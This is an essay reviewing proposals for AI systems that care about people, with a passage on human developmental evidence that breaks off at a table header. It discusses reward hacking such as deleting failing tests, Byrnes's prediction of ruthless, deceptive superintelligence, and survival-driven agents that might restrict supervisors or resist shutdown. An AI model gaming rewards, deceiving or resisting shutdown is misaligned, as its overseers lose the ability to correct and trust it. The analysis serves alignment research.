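Eating is always the best action for an uncoupled Possessor, because spending a step passing food exposes it to a drop in its own energy. Uncoupled Possessors therefore rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe the Partner. Coupled Possessors learned to sustain both agents even when they could not observe the Partner, so understanding was not the reason they helped. Understanding did make their help more efficient, since those that could not observe the Partner gave it too much food, while those that could passed food more often when its energy was low.

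In the second environment, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to a Partner stuck at the far end. Yoshida and Man also tested whether the Possessor could do this without direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers computed from its energy by a fixed function that both agents shared. The Possessor learned to decode its own expressions and then applied the decoder to the Partner's, much as a person who knows how hunger feels might recognise it in someone else's face. The table gives the average run length in steps, over 20 runs per condition.

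| Possessor | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the Partner only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

A Partner that starts at the ideal energy level and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps, so the figures in the first row suggest that an uncoupled Possessor hardly fed it. This was true even when the Possessor used its own bodily states to understand the Partner. In this experiment, sympathy did not come with simulating another agent, which is how some philosophers and neuroscientists think people understand each other.

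Unexpectedly, coupled Possessors kept their Partners alive far longer than uncoupled ones did even when the decoder had random settings (second column), though the results varied widely from run to run. Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation, and the effect did not appear in the food-sharing environment.

In the third environment, both agents could move freely, but at each step either had a small chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. A coupled agent could learn to fetch food for an immobile partner. Agents that only observed their partners did not learn to help, even though a partner they rescued might later have rescued them.

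In these environments, self-interest gave a Possessor close to its ideal state little reason to keep its Partner alive, even though a run ended for both agents when either one failed. The agent earns reward for reductions in drive, and over a whole run these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, apart from a small discount on later rewards. A Possessor near its ideal state has almost no reward left to gain, so it loses almost nothing when the run ends. If Yoshida and Man had rewarded it for every step it survived, it might have learned to feed the Partner out of self-interest.

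### Byrnes on search and imitation

The designers of these small agents decided in advance whether an agent would care about its partner. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue with an invented optimist, Steven Byrnes (2026) predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and disregard human lives whenever this serves its ends, unless someone invents a way to make it care about people.

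He begins by arguing that an AI able to run innovative companies for years, or invent new fields of science, could not be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the right ones, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

One is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do. The search doesn't favour gentle means over harsh ones unless the objective does. Byrnes says that these algorithms turn mild objectives into extreme ones. For example, an AI that wants a person to be happy searches for whatever makes that most probable, which may be forced drugging, as with the heroin drip. Similarly, a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught. He cites the experience of researchers who built such systems in the 2010s and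 a 2020 article by the AI company DeepMind on specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective while defeating its purpose.

This problem can arise even when λ is not 0. The agent that drugs people does give weight to their state, but measures it wrongly. In the prisoner's dilemma, G_other was the partner's real payoff, which the programmers knew exactly, but nobody has an exact figure for how well a person's life is going.

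The other explanation of competence is imitation. A language model that can predict what a person would write next can also write it. Byrnes attributes nearly all the abilities of language models to learning by imitation. He accepts that such models are not ruthless by default, because they imitate people who are not ruthless.

Byrnes does not find this reassuring about superintelligence. If language models keep relying on imitation, he expects them never to get far beyond the human data, and some other kind of AI to overtake them. If someone modifies them to get far beyond it, the modification will have to draw on the full power of search. He thinks both routes lead to ruthlessness by default and considers the first more likely. His example of what search can achieve is humanity, which invented language, science and industry with the same brain design it had in Pleistocene Africa and without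 outside training data. Evolution also gave people social instincts, and he hopes programmers will work out an equivalent for AI.

### Whether imitation could carry concern forward

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* makes a better case against the post's view than the invented optimist does. The commenter suggests that applying reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from people might produce one that searches hard for ways to reach its goals, but whose goals are human-like because its training began with imitating humans. The model might also imitate how people invent things. Social instincts influence how human inventors pursue their ends, so a good enough imitation would pursue its ends under the same influence. The commenter adds that a language model with a poor memory might still invent things by using an external memory, just as competent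 adults who forgot everything after an hour could perhaps do so by keeping obsessive notes.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. For the models to have built new sciences by then, as humanity did, something must have determined which new ideas they kept. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argues, errors would pile up until the whole enterprise failed. A reliable filter has to be grounded in results, which brings consequentialism back. Over the centuries, the models' behavior would depend more on this filter and less on pretraining.

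He also doubts that language models can copy how humans learn. If a model were trained on the diaries of a thousand people who spent a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, he expects it would learn the mathematics and the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not the general ability to make sense of an unfamiliar subject.

How much pretraining's influence fades must depend on what the filter tests. Selecting theories whose predictions come true puts no obvious pressure on a model's attitude to people. Physicists, for example, discard theories on experimental grounds throughout their careers without caring less about their children. Selecting plans that make money does put pressure on that attitude, because a model that avoids harming people will reject some profitable plans. Commercial developers have reason to train on both kinds of result.

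If Byrnes is right about the fading, early exposure to good examples would not be enough to make a model's concern for people last. A model that absorbed this concern in pretraining would have it from the start and still lose it. To last, the concern would have to be part of the rule that selects new learning, as in LeCun's fixed cost module.

The commenter is not much more hopeful than Byrnes about how things will go in practice. The commenter thinks some combination of language models, reinforcement learning and better memory could probably produce the inventors in the box, but that developers would likely make them ruthless by accident unless they really knew what they were doing.

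### The evidence from language models

Byrnes conceded in February 2026 that the language models of the time were not ruthless sociopaths. This does not favour either side, because Byrnes expects a system that mostly imitates people to behave mildly, and his opponents expect it to stay mild when it does more than imitate.

Evidence about where the models' abilities come from is more useful. Byrnes thinks pretraining supplies nearly all of these abilities, and he cites 2025 papers by Karan and Du, Venhoff and colleagues, and Yue and colleagues. He says they downplay the role of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns reward when an automatic check confirms its answer, as in mathematics or programming. If he is right, the models in those papers were still mainly imitators. The commenter objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training,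 so findings about earlier models may soon be out of date.

Even if the papers' claims about abilities are correct, they do not settle what the models pursue. Training can change what a model tries to do even when it adds little to what the model can do. A model trained on enough programmers' conversations has already learned that deleting a failing test makes it disappear. It needs no new skill to start deleting tests, only a reward that depends on the number of failures.

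Laukkonen and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reflect on their principles. Like Meffert's instruction, the prompt strengthened the response. The model's safety score improved, but this does not show how it would rank a considerate plan against a profitable one without the prompt.

An observer also cannot tell from good conduct alone whether an agent cares about people. In the prisoner's dilemma of Albarracin and colleagues, pairs of agents that counted a partner's loss as a gain both betrayed in 100% of rounds, and pairs that were merely indifferent did so in 99.9%, so an observer could not have told spite from indifference. Concern is just as hard to identify. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that gave its partner's payoff a weight (λ) of 0.3 and had a little foresight cooperated nearly as often as one with a λ of 0.6. Similarly, a chatbot whose developers retrain it after complaints earns approval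 by giving considerate answers, whatever it would otherwise pursue.

Researchers could test the two accounts by training copies of a single pretrained model on results for different lengths of time, then observing how each copy treats people when unkindness brings an advantage and no penalty. On Byrnes's account, copies trained for longer should treat people steadily worse. If the commenter's more hopeful reply is right, they should become more capable but still treat people about as well as the original model did.

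## Proposed designs for machines that care about others

Developers need a design for concern for people before they can build it into an AI system, whether early or late. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AI systems should have something like maternal instincts, a proposal that prompted LeCun's list of hard-wired guardrails. Hinton said that a baby and its mother were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He also said that he did not know how to build such instincts technically.

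His comparison describes the result he hopes for but not the mechanism that would produce it. A baby's cry distresses its mother, and her own baby's cry usually distresses her most. An engineer would need counterparts for the cry, the distress and whatever determines whose cries matter. The baby's control is also limited, since a baby can get its mother out of bed but has no say in where the family lives. Other researchers have examined the mechanism in more detail.

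### Vulnerable machines

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed machines that have to keep themselves within viable limits. According to Wyrick's summary in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), a machine that must look after a "virtual body" gains a vulnerability and a drive for self-preservation similar to those of living beings. As it works to stay in balance, it may come to behave intelligently, and perhaps with empathy.

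Christov-Moore, Damasio and colleagues describe the idea in terms of reinforcement learning. Their agent differs from an ordinary learning agent in two ways. Events in its world can change its own parts, for example by blurring its camera or weakening its motors. It can also die, meaning that it enters a terminal state where its actions have no effect and nobody resets it. In a simulation, programmers could add noise to its sensors as damage accumulates, let its motors lose strength, and tie its computing time to an energy store that steadily drains. The agent drifts towards the terminal state unless it keeps working to avoid it.

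The agent's forecasts of its own survival give it a simple form of feeling. Events have positive valence if they improve the forecast and negative valence if they worsen it. A threat that the agent cannot resolve causes stress, which signals that its policy or world model needs revision.

To survive for a long time in an unpredictable world, the agent has to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore give it a drive towards empowerment, its capacity to influence the variety of its future states. The usual measure is

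empowerment = max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is the amount of information that the action carries about that state, in bits. "Max" means that the agent chooses among its actions in whatever way makes this amount largest. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A nursing-home robot that can reach eight different states has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a jammed wheel leaves it only four, it has 2 bits. A wrecked robot stays in the same state whatever it does, so it has none.

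Christov-Moore and colleagues describe two ways this drive could lead a machine to care about others. The first is dependence. If a technician's help would double the robot's reachable states from eight to sixteen, the technician is worth one bit to the robot, which then has a reason to keep the technician healthy and able to work. The second is a blurred boundary between self and others. The agent is part of the world it models and controls its own body imperfectly, so there is no sharp line between itself and everything else. If it can predict other agents and coordinate with them, it may start to treat them as extensions of itself and protect their options as it protects its own. The researchers compare this with how quickly social animals identify with others that mimic them or move in time with them.

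Neither route clearly leads the robot to care about the patient. She cannot repair the robot, so she adds nothing to its empowerment, and a confused or frightened patient is hard to predict. Dependence can even work against people, because a supervisor who may switch the robot off threatens its options, and it could gain by restricting the supervisor. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents can gain in the short term by restricting others, but they call this "frequently maladaptive" in an open-ended world, where cooperation opens more possibilities for everyone. The agents that worry people most are those powerful enough to need no partners, and for them restricting others is least likely to be maladaptive.

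The paper reports no experiment of its own but cites a simulation of an agent and a pet in which the agent sought the greatest variety of future actions and states. When the agent's representation included the pet's states, the agent gave up some freedom so that the pet could move more, although it had no explicit goal of helping. But by including the pet, the programmers had already made its movements count toward the agent's goal. The agent also sought variety rather than welfare, and a patient who tosses and turns in pain provides more variety than one who is asleep.

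Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite Yoshida and Man's finding that agents helped a partner only when the partner's need was part of their own drive. This supports adding the coupling directly. It does not show that vulnerability alone leads to care, but it is not a fair test of the dependence route either, because the agents had little to gain from staying alive.

The researchers also expect vulnerable agents to be cautious. An agent that has learned to keep its future options open should avoid drastic acts that are hard to undo, such as smashing a jar instead of taking off its lid. But an act that is irreversible for someone else need not be irreversible for the agent. For example, a patient's death ends all her options but may leave the robot's unchanged.

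### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) starts from the drives that make people kind to each other. He assumes a future AI that learns much as the human brain does and for which programmers can write any reward function they like. He argues that innate drives serve as the reward function in people.

Two of these drives interest Byrnes most. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when they think a friend feels pleasure and bad when they think a friend is suffering. The same mechanism produces Approval Reward when people think about a friend who is thinking about them. Approval Reward makes people want their friends to like and admire them, and later leads them to feel pride, because they learn to imagine how people they admire would see them. Both rewards reverse for enemies, so people enjoy an enemy's suffering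 and pick fights. Byrnes would leave this reversal out of an AI by permanently fixing the setting that distinguishes friends from enemies at "friend". He is not sure this would be harmless, because an AI incapable of spite might have trouble simulating the feelings of people who are capable of it.

Sympathy Reward on its own leads to forced bliss, like the heroin drip in his objection to LeCun. Approval Reward is meant to prevent this, because someone who takes pride in respecting other people's wishes does not drug them against their will.

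Deciding who counts as a friend is a separate problem. Human brains seem to have innate detectors for faces, gaits, speech and soft touch, which reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria, though people disagree about cases such as flies. Programmers could give an AI similar detectors with existing techniques, but it might still ignore some people or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes notes that people often avoid empathising because it hurts, and the nursing-home robot could do the same for selfish reasons. If thinking about a patient's pain brings it negative reward, it can increase its reward either by relieving the pain or by not thinking about her.

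Byrnes considers at length whether good behaviour would survive extreme inequality of power, and presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks people often behave well because they might get caught, whereas a superintelligence could plan lies that nobody would ever detect. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so that they adored it even more.

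The optimist answers that pride does not require an audience. People try to live up to the standards of a cartoon character, who does not exist and whom they have no reason to brainwash. Byrnes himself hates the idea of someone catching him in a lie, even one the other person wouldn't mind, but he readily contradicts people who will think less of him for it. He is protecting his image of himself as honest. The pessimist points out that people with unchecked power, like people without company, often start behaving badly or erratically, so pride may need occasional real social contact to last. Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive a large difference in power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way.

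Byrnes sees two ways to make an AI honest. The first is for it to learn honesty because people it admires approve of honesty. He distrusts this approach because approval always rewards the appearance of honesty, but only sometimes the real thing. He also doubts that the AI would learn sincere honesty first, giving developers a chance to lock it in before the AI discovered flattery, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers to start with a non-social drive, a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He thinks this drive grows into pride in finding and sharing the truth in some people, including himself, but he is still unsure how.

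The two rewards must also be balanced. Sympathy Reward overwhelms pride if it is too strong and does nothing if it is too weak. Byrnes infers that a suitable range should lie in between, but grants that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting. An AI that follows social norms but also wants bliss might gradually shift the norms until they permit what it wants.

The proposal is a theory of human motives drawn from neuroscience and everyday behaviour, and nobody has built a machine to test it. Byrnes's favourite application is an AI that loves working out the truth about the risks of superintelligence and tells people what it finds. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives less.

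He thinks the mechanisms behind love are not interestingly different from those behind the two rewards, so love does not require a separate design. If he is right, an engineer who tried to build the maternal instincts Hinton proposes would face the same problems of balance, moral circle and power.

### A self before empathy

Zeng and colleagues base their model on the evolution of mammals. Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, they trace morality to the care of offspring, which gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. Animals became anxious when they were separated or excluded, and found affection and approval rewarding. The researchers want AI to acquire the abilities behind this behaviour in a fixed order.

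The machine first develops a sense of self by learning to perceive its own body, gathering experiences, recognising what its actions cause and learning what it can do. It then builds on this to develop theory of mind and affective empathy, then moral intuition, and finally moral reasoning. The nursing-home robot would have to learn what it is like to strain its own joint. It would then recognise that its quick turn made the woman cry out, use its experience of strain to understand her pain, and come to avoid hurting her much as it avoids damaging itself.

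Zeng and colleagues cite two studies, led by members of their own group, in which agents combined empathy with theory of mind and the ability to imagine themselves in another's position. The agents put altruism first when their interests conflicted with someone else's. The researchers describe this as an initial demonstration of moral intuition.

Wyrick looked in small neural networks for an analogue of mirror neurons, a possible building block of such empathy. These neurons, first identified in macaque monkeys, are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Wyrick trained networks on a cooperative game called Frog and Toad, in which loss of energy stood for distress, and found that some came to use shared patterns to represent their own situation and the other player's. This happened when the size of the network suited the task and the fortunes of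 the two players were linked. Wyrick's explanation is that a network with limited capacity has to reuse the same patterns for itself and for others, while an oversized one can memorise every situation separately.

If larger systems work the same way, greater capacity might weaken this basis for empathy, though large networks also have far more situations to represent. The experiment used supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct answers. It can therefore show how a network represents help its trainer taught it to give, but not whether an agent pursuing its own reward would help.

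The main weakness in Zeng and colleagues' design is that a machine's experience may be a poor guide to a person's. They hope the machine will follow the rule "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", but a robot has no hips or bedsores, so it might be comfortable being turned quickly in bed when a patient would not be. The more a machine's body differs from a human one, the more it has to learn from people about what they experience.

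Today's systems have not followed the proposed order either. Zeng and colleagues themselves report that language models can already understand and induce false beliefs in others, which is a large part of theory of mind, and they warn that an AI could use this ability to evade oversight. They also hold that current systems process information without real understanding, but a system can deceive people with or without real understanding.

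### Four contemplative principles

Laukkonen and colleagues describe their Buddhist principles partly in the language of active inference. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and it learns and acts to reduce its prediction errors. It gives each signal or belief a precision, which is a weight for how much confidence to place in it.

To implement mindfulness, designers add a layer that monitors the system's attention and new subgoals and raises an alarm when they go astray. For emptiness, they lower the precision of the system's highest goals so that new evidence can revise them. For non-duality, they model the agent and its surroundings together, without strongly assuming that the two are separate. For boundless care, they give high precision to signs of distress in others, so that someone's suffering registers as an error the system has to reduce.

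The researchers tested contemplative instructions on GPT-4o, but not the mechanisms proposed here. They gave the model 100 harmful requests from the AILuminate benchmark under seven conditions, one with no added instructions and six with contemplative ones. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 0 to 100. The average was 59.4 with no added instructions and 74.7 with all four principles combined. Boundless care alone scored 71.6, non-duality 71.3 and mindfulness 69.4. Emptiness scored 64.7, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

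These scores measure more than safety, since harmfulness accounted for only 20% of the grade. Wisdom, empathetic tone, constructive guidance and the admission of uncertainty together accounted for 50%, and the combined instructions asked for compassion and honesty about uncertainty. A 30-point rise in the average for those four criteria alone would have raised the total by 15 points, almost exactly the improvement the researchers found. In one of their examples, a student wants help cheating in a test. Without instructions, the model briefly refused. With the instruction on boundless care, it also refused, but sympathised with the student and suggested ways to prepare. The second answer may well be better, but it is no safer than the first. The difference was more substantial in another example, where the model was asked how to damage someone's moral reputation. It gave advice under the standard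 condition and suggested respectful dialogue under the contemplative one.

The principles may also conflict. A system that treats every goal as open to revision might treat its compassion the same way, and a clever argument could then persuade it to stop caring. Laukkonen and colleagues want the principle of emptiness to apply even to itself, and they rely on boundless care to keep the system benevolent. But the same openness would make mistakes easier to correct, which would help if the developers' first idea of wisdom turned out to be wrong.

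### What has to come before the world model

These designs differ in how much they require before an AI learns to predict the world.

| Design | Before or during training of the world model | Possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable machines | A body that can suffer damage, and a terminal state | A direct link to another's needs; no answer on whether vulnerability itself could come late |
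| Sympathy and Approval Reward | A reward function that programmers can rewrite | Labels for human emotions, then both rewards |
| Self-and-empathy models | A sense of self, then theory of mind and empathy | Moral reasoning, continued outside correction |
| Contemplative principles | Only the version that uses a new architecture | Written principles and rewards for contemplative reasoning |
| Maternal instincts | No answer | No answer |

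Christov-Moore and colleagues give a technical reason for making an agent vulnerable from the outset. Its world model has to predict how well its sensors and motors will work, so the model cannot be built on the assumption that they are permanently reliable. The researchers do not compare an agent that was vulnerable from the start with one that became vulnerable later.

Byrnes leans towards building the world model first. For Sympathy Reward to work, programmers have to know which of the AI's internal concepts stand for human emotions. He suggests letting the AI watch large amounts of video until it forms these concepts by itself, after which the programmers would find and label them. Approval Reward would also need conversations with live people. He also considers giving the AI emotions of its own, from which it could learn to recognise emotions in others. He isn't sure that his preferred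 route to honesty would work if the AI had no emotions.

Labelling late brings its own dilemma. If programmers keep correcting the labels, the AI may learn to satisfy whatever produces the labels instead of what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AI's concepts keep changing and the old labels lose their meaning, much as a fixed cost module could stop tracking pain. Byrnes tentatively prefers to keep updating the labels. He also leans against locking in present-day values, and hopes the AI would use its own foresight to preserve the important ones.

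He imagines that a laboratory already has a powerful and ruthless brain-like AI and asks him what reward function to write. Time is short because other groups will probably have built the same kind of AI within a year or two, and possibly within months. The deadline has little to do with any network becoming rigid, since retraining from scratch is quick and cheap in this scenario and a bad first attempt is easy to replace.

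Laukkonen and colleagues propose three methods: building the principles into a new architecture, adapting Constitutional AI to use a "wisdom charter" as its list of principles, and rewarding contemplative steps in a model's chain of thought. Developers could apply the last two to an existing language model. They could also train an existing model to represent itself and others more similarly, another technique the researchers list. Laukkonen and colleagues expect the new architecture to hold up better as the model's abilities grow, but they have not tested this.

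Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, ask whether care for others "can be added late in development" or has to be part of the foundation. Animals learn how the world works by acting in it, and humans then build language on that knowledge. Developers of many AI systems for robots work in the opposite order, starting with a language model and then adding vision and movement. Animals also have needs from the beginning. Their brains predict what the body will need and act to supply it, which gives animals their own measure of good and bad before anyone teaches them one.

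The paper argues that later abilities reuse these early systems. For example, the brain's grid cells help an animal track its position, and their activity can appear before the animal has any experience of navigating. In one study, people learned how competent and popular some fictional characters were. When they later made social judgements about the characters, the brain region that contains grid cells showed a pattern of activity similar to the one it shows during navigation. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, human care for others similarly rests on systems that regulate the body and produce emotion. If they are right, an AI without such systems has nothing comparable to reuse.

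That argument is about brains, and Pezzulo and colleagues do not claim that every other order must fail. They say nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. Active and passive learning might even produce similar representations of some things, such as space. The biological route would also be difficult to follow. Experience in the physical world is slow to gather and takes a lot of computing to process, whereas text is compact and plentiful. Engineers also cannot yet get precise enough instructions from biology.

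### Survival and shutdown

A machine that works to stay alive has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off. For example, an agent that maximises empowerment would have none while it is off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they argue that powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They also suggest that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share some of people's priorities. However, people most need to correct a machine when its priorities are wrong, and such a machine shares fewer of theirs.

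Designers could reduce the conflict by making shutdown routine. In this framework, a state is terminal if the agent's own world model contains no states that follow it. A robot that staff switch off every night and on every morning could learn to treat shutdown like sleep. Routine shutdowns would not help when staff want to scrap the robot, and might not help when they want to change its goals.

Another option is to reduce the agent's concern for itself. Yoshida and Man added a partner's need to the agent's own, and a designer could keep the partner's need but give the agent's less weight. The agent would then look after itself mainly so that it could keep looking after its partner. But it would still have a reason to resist shutdown while the partner was hungry.

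Byrnes faces the same difficulty even though his truth-seeking AI has no drive to survive. It will escape control and act on its own if it cares too much about the future, but neglect the questions that matter if it cares too little. He thinks a middle setting is possible because some people seem to have it. Any agent that cares about results may therefore resist shutdown, and a survival drive gives it another reason to resist, one that remains even when nobody needs the machine any more.

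### Machines that might suffer

If researchers build a machine that minds its own damage, they may have built one that suffers. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Developers can copy software easily, so one such machine could lead to suffering on an enormous scale. Learning by trial and error makes the problem worse, since vulnerable machines would have to go through hunger, damage and failure many times to learn to avoid them.

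One reply is that a machine can function in these useful ways without feeling anything. Laukkonen and colleagues expect functional counterparts of their principles to improve behaviour even in a system that has no experiences. For example, a robot can avoid danger by tracking a number that rises with damage, and nobody has shown that such a robot feels pain. But the researchers also consider it an open question whether a system can grasp contemplative wisdom without consciousness. They suggest that truly aligned AI may require experience, in which case a machine that can safely care for people would also be able to suffer.

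Byrnes's preferred method carries less of this risk, since programmers would label what the AI knows about human emotions and would not deliberately give it emotions of its own. They would still give it negative reward when it thinks about someone in pain, and whether that could amount to suffering is as uncertain as it is for the damage signal.

Zeng and colleagues accept that advanced AI may have moral claims. They expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and they want people to treat it with empathy in return. This would make late correction harder even if the machine did not resist, because people would hesitate to delete it and train another if they believed it could suffer and had a right to exist. A moratorium until 2050 would prevent this, but it would also stop work on any design whose concern for others depends on real feeling, while developers remained free to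 build more capable systems without such feeling.

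## Evidence from human development on early and late learning of care

Advocates of early action often draw analogies to human development. Zeng and colleagues compare present AI to a child, and Minai compares a base model to an adult raised by wolves. These analogies support a deadline for building in safety only if people who do not learn to care about others in childhood struggle to learn it later, and only if the reason they struggle also applies to machines.

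### Sensitive and critical periods

A sensitive period is a stage of development in which an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it would later. It is called a critical period if later experience cannot make up for what was missing. Accent learning has a sensitive period. A child who moves abroad at four usually ends up sounding like a native speaker, while an adult who moves can still learn the language well but usually keeps a foreign accent. Sight comes closer to having a critical period. If a child is born with a dense cataract and surgeons remove it years later, the child may still see poorly even with a clear eye, because the visual part of the brain developed without a sharp image.

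A sensitive period in an AI system's training would make late correction slower and more expensive, while a critical period would make it impossible, though only for the network that had passed through it.

To detect either kind of period, researchers would have to give similar children the same amount of the same experience at different ages. They cannot withhold affection from children for an experiment, so they rely on accidents, treatment programmes and one unusual trial in Romania. In much of this evidence, people who started earlier also had more of the experience, which makes it hard to separate the effects of timing and quantity.

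### Brain damage in infancy and in adulthood

In 1999, Antonio Damasio, who now argues for vulnerable machines, and other neurologists in Iowa described two young adults with early damage to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well.

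When the girl was three, adults noticed that punishment hardly affected her. By 14 she needed residential treatment. She stole, lied constantly and attacked people, and she was later dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The boy's problems were milder until he left school. As an adult he ran up debts, threatened people, committed clumsy thefts and neglected his child. Neither patient showed guilt or remorse. Both had grown up in stable homes with devoted, college-educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally.

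The two patients had normal intelligence, but they approached moral problems mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, as 10-year-olds typically do. In a gambling game, they kept choosing cards that paid well immediately but lost more in the long run. Most people begin to sweat slightly before they pick a risky card. The patients never developed this response, although they sweated normally when they heard a sudden loud noise.

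People who suffer similar damage as adults also choose badly in the gambling game and lack the warning sweat. But the more than 25 such patients the neurologists had studied could still explain social rules and solve moral problems in the laboratory. They seldom stole or became violent, and they were usually the main victims of their own poor decisions. They had learned the rules over decades with an undamaged brain, whereas the two early patients may never have learned them.

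Young brains often compensate for injury. Children who lose the whole left half of the cerebral cortex at a similar age grow up with language problems that seem milder than these two patients' social problems. The neurologists suggested that the damage had disrupted a system that controls reward and punishment, and that other regions need this system to learn social rules. In the notation used for the nursing-home robot, the patients had lost part of R, and years of good examples did not replace it.

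Two patients are too few to establish a general rule, and these two differed from typical psychopaths. Their aggression was impulsive rather than calculated, and their attempts to hide their misdeeds were transparent and almost childlike.

*Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) examined a larger group with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the region. *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer* (Ulu, 2014) reports that eight patients had suffered the damage by the age of 16 and six as adults, and that they were compared with nine people with early damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people.

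Participants read short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), the patients with early damage were more willing than any other group to break a moral rule for their own benefit, for example by harming an annoying boss. Those injured before age five were the most willing. Patients injured as adults rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did. Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar self-serving pattern when they reanalysed answers from criminals with psychopathy.

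The patients with early damage did approve of most acts that broke a rule to protect other people, such as lying to save someone from injury. The researchers concluded that these patients appreciate others' welfare but have trouble weighing it against their own interests. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, such a person would have a λ above zero but too low to outweigh self-interest.

The age trend depends on only eight people with early damage, and a person's answers about an imaginary boss are weak evidence of how they would treat a real one. The trend could also appear without a sensitive period, if people learned equally well at every age but needed this region while they were learning. Someone injured at forty would have had forty years to learn from other people's reactions before the injury, while someone injured at three would have had only three. To show that the learning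 must happen early, doctors would have to repair the region in a twenty-year-old and see whether the learning still failed, which nobody can do.

The adult patients are better evidence that early learning lasts. Erik Asp, one of the researchers, says that once a person has learned the basic rules, later damage to the region does not disturb judgements about simple self-interest. This is relevant to premise 3, which requires good values to be easier to lose than to add. Some of the patients' moral judgements survived the loss of a region that had probably helped to form them. Their conduct was less robust, since damage in adulthood can still disrupt real-life decisions.

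### Foster care after an orphanage

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied the effects of a change in experience rather than an injury. It began in 2001 with 136 children from six Romanian institutions, aged 6 to 31 months, with an average age of 22 months. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families and which would stay in the institutions. The foster parents received special training and support. The researchers also recruited 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

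Timing seemed to matter for attachment, the bond that leads a young child to seek comfort from a particular carer. At three and a half, children who had entered foster care before their second birthday were more likely to be securely attached than those who had entered later. But the trial randomized only who entered foster care, and the children's age at entry depended on how old they were when the trial began. Those who entered earlier had also spent less time in an institution and, by three and a half, more time with a family, either of which might explain the difference.

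Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys*, followed the children to age 12 and measured callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and empathy, which can be early signs of psychopathy. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review of research on children who grew up outside their families, reports that the groups in this study did not differ significantly in their overall scores on a questionnaire for parents and carers. But it also reports that children assigned to stay in institutions were 7.2 times more likely to score above a cut-off for high levels of these traits.

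Foster care may therefore have helped mainly the children at greatest risk, or the difference may depend on where the cut-off happened to fall. The benefit was stronger in boys than in girls. Among boys, how carers responded to a boy's distress at three and a half helped explain the benefit, but the carers' warmth did not. This is some of the best experimental support for the idea that children learn concern partly from how others treat them. However, the researchers randomly assigned families, not styles of parenting, so a boy's temperament may have influenced how his carers responded to him.

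Every child in the trial had already spent time in an institution, so the benefits of foster care show that later experience can repair some of the effects of early deprivation. The trial cannot show when help comes too late, because no group entered foster care at age eight or twelve.

The later results suggest that care continues to matter after infancy. According to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, 16-year-olds from the foster-care group were less irritable than those randomly assigned to remain in institutions. Adolescents who were not living with a family at 16 were also more irritable than those who were. Living with a family may have reduced irritability, but families may also have found it harder to keep an irritable teenager.

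In another trial, which started much later in life, researchers gave adolescents in foster care (average age almost 15) a six-week group course meant to develop empathy and acceptance of others. The course had no significant effect on their callous-unemotional traits. But six weeks of classes are hardly comparable to years in a family, so this result does not show that the adolescents were too old to change.

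### Treating offenders with psychopathy

The most discouraging evidence about late treatment comes from a maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. In the 1960s, the hospital set up a therapeutic community, where patients lived together and treated one another, to help mentally disordered offenders develop empathy and responsibility. *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (Rice, Harris and Cormier, 1992) compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the community with untreated offenders, most of whom had gone to prison, matched on age, criminal history and offence. Follow-up averaged more than ten years. The table gives the share who committed another violent offence.

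| Group | Untreated | Treated |
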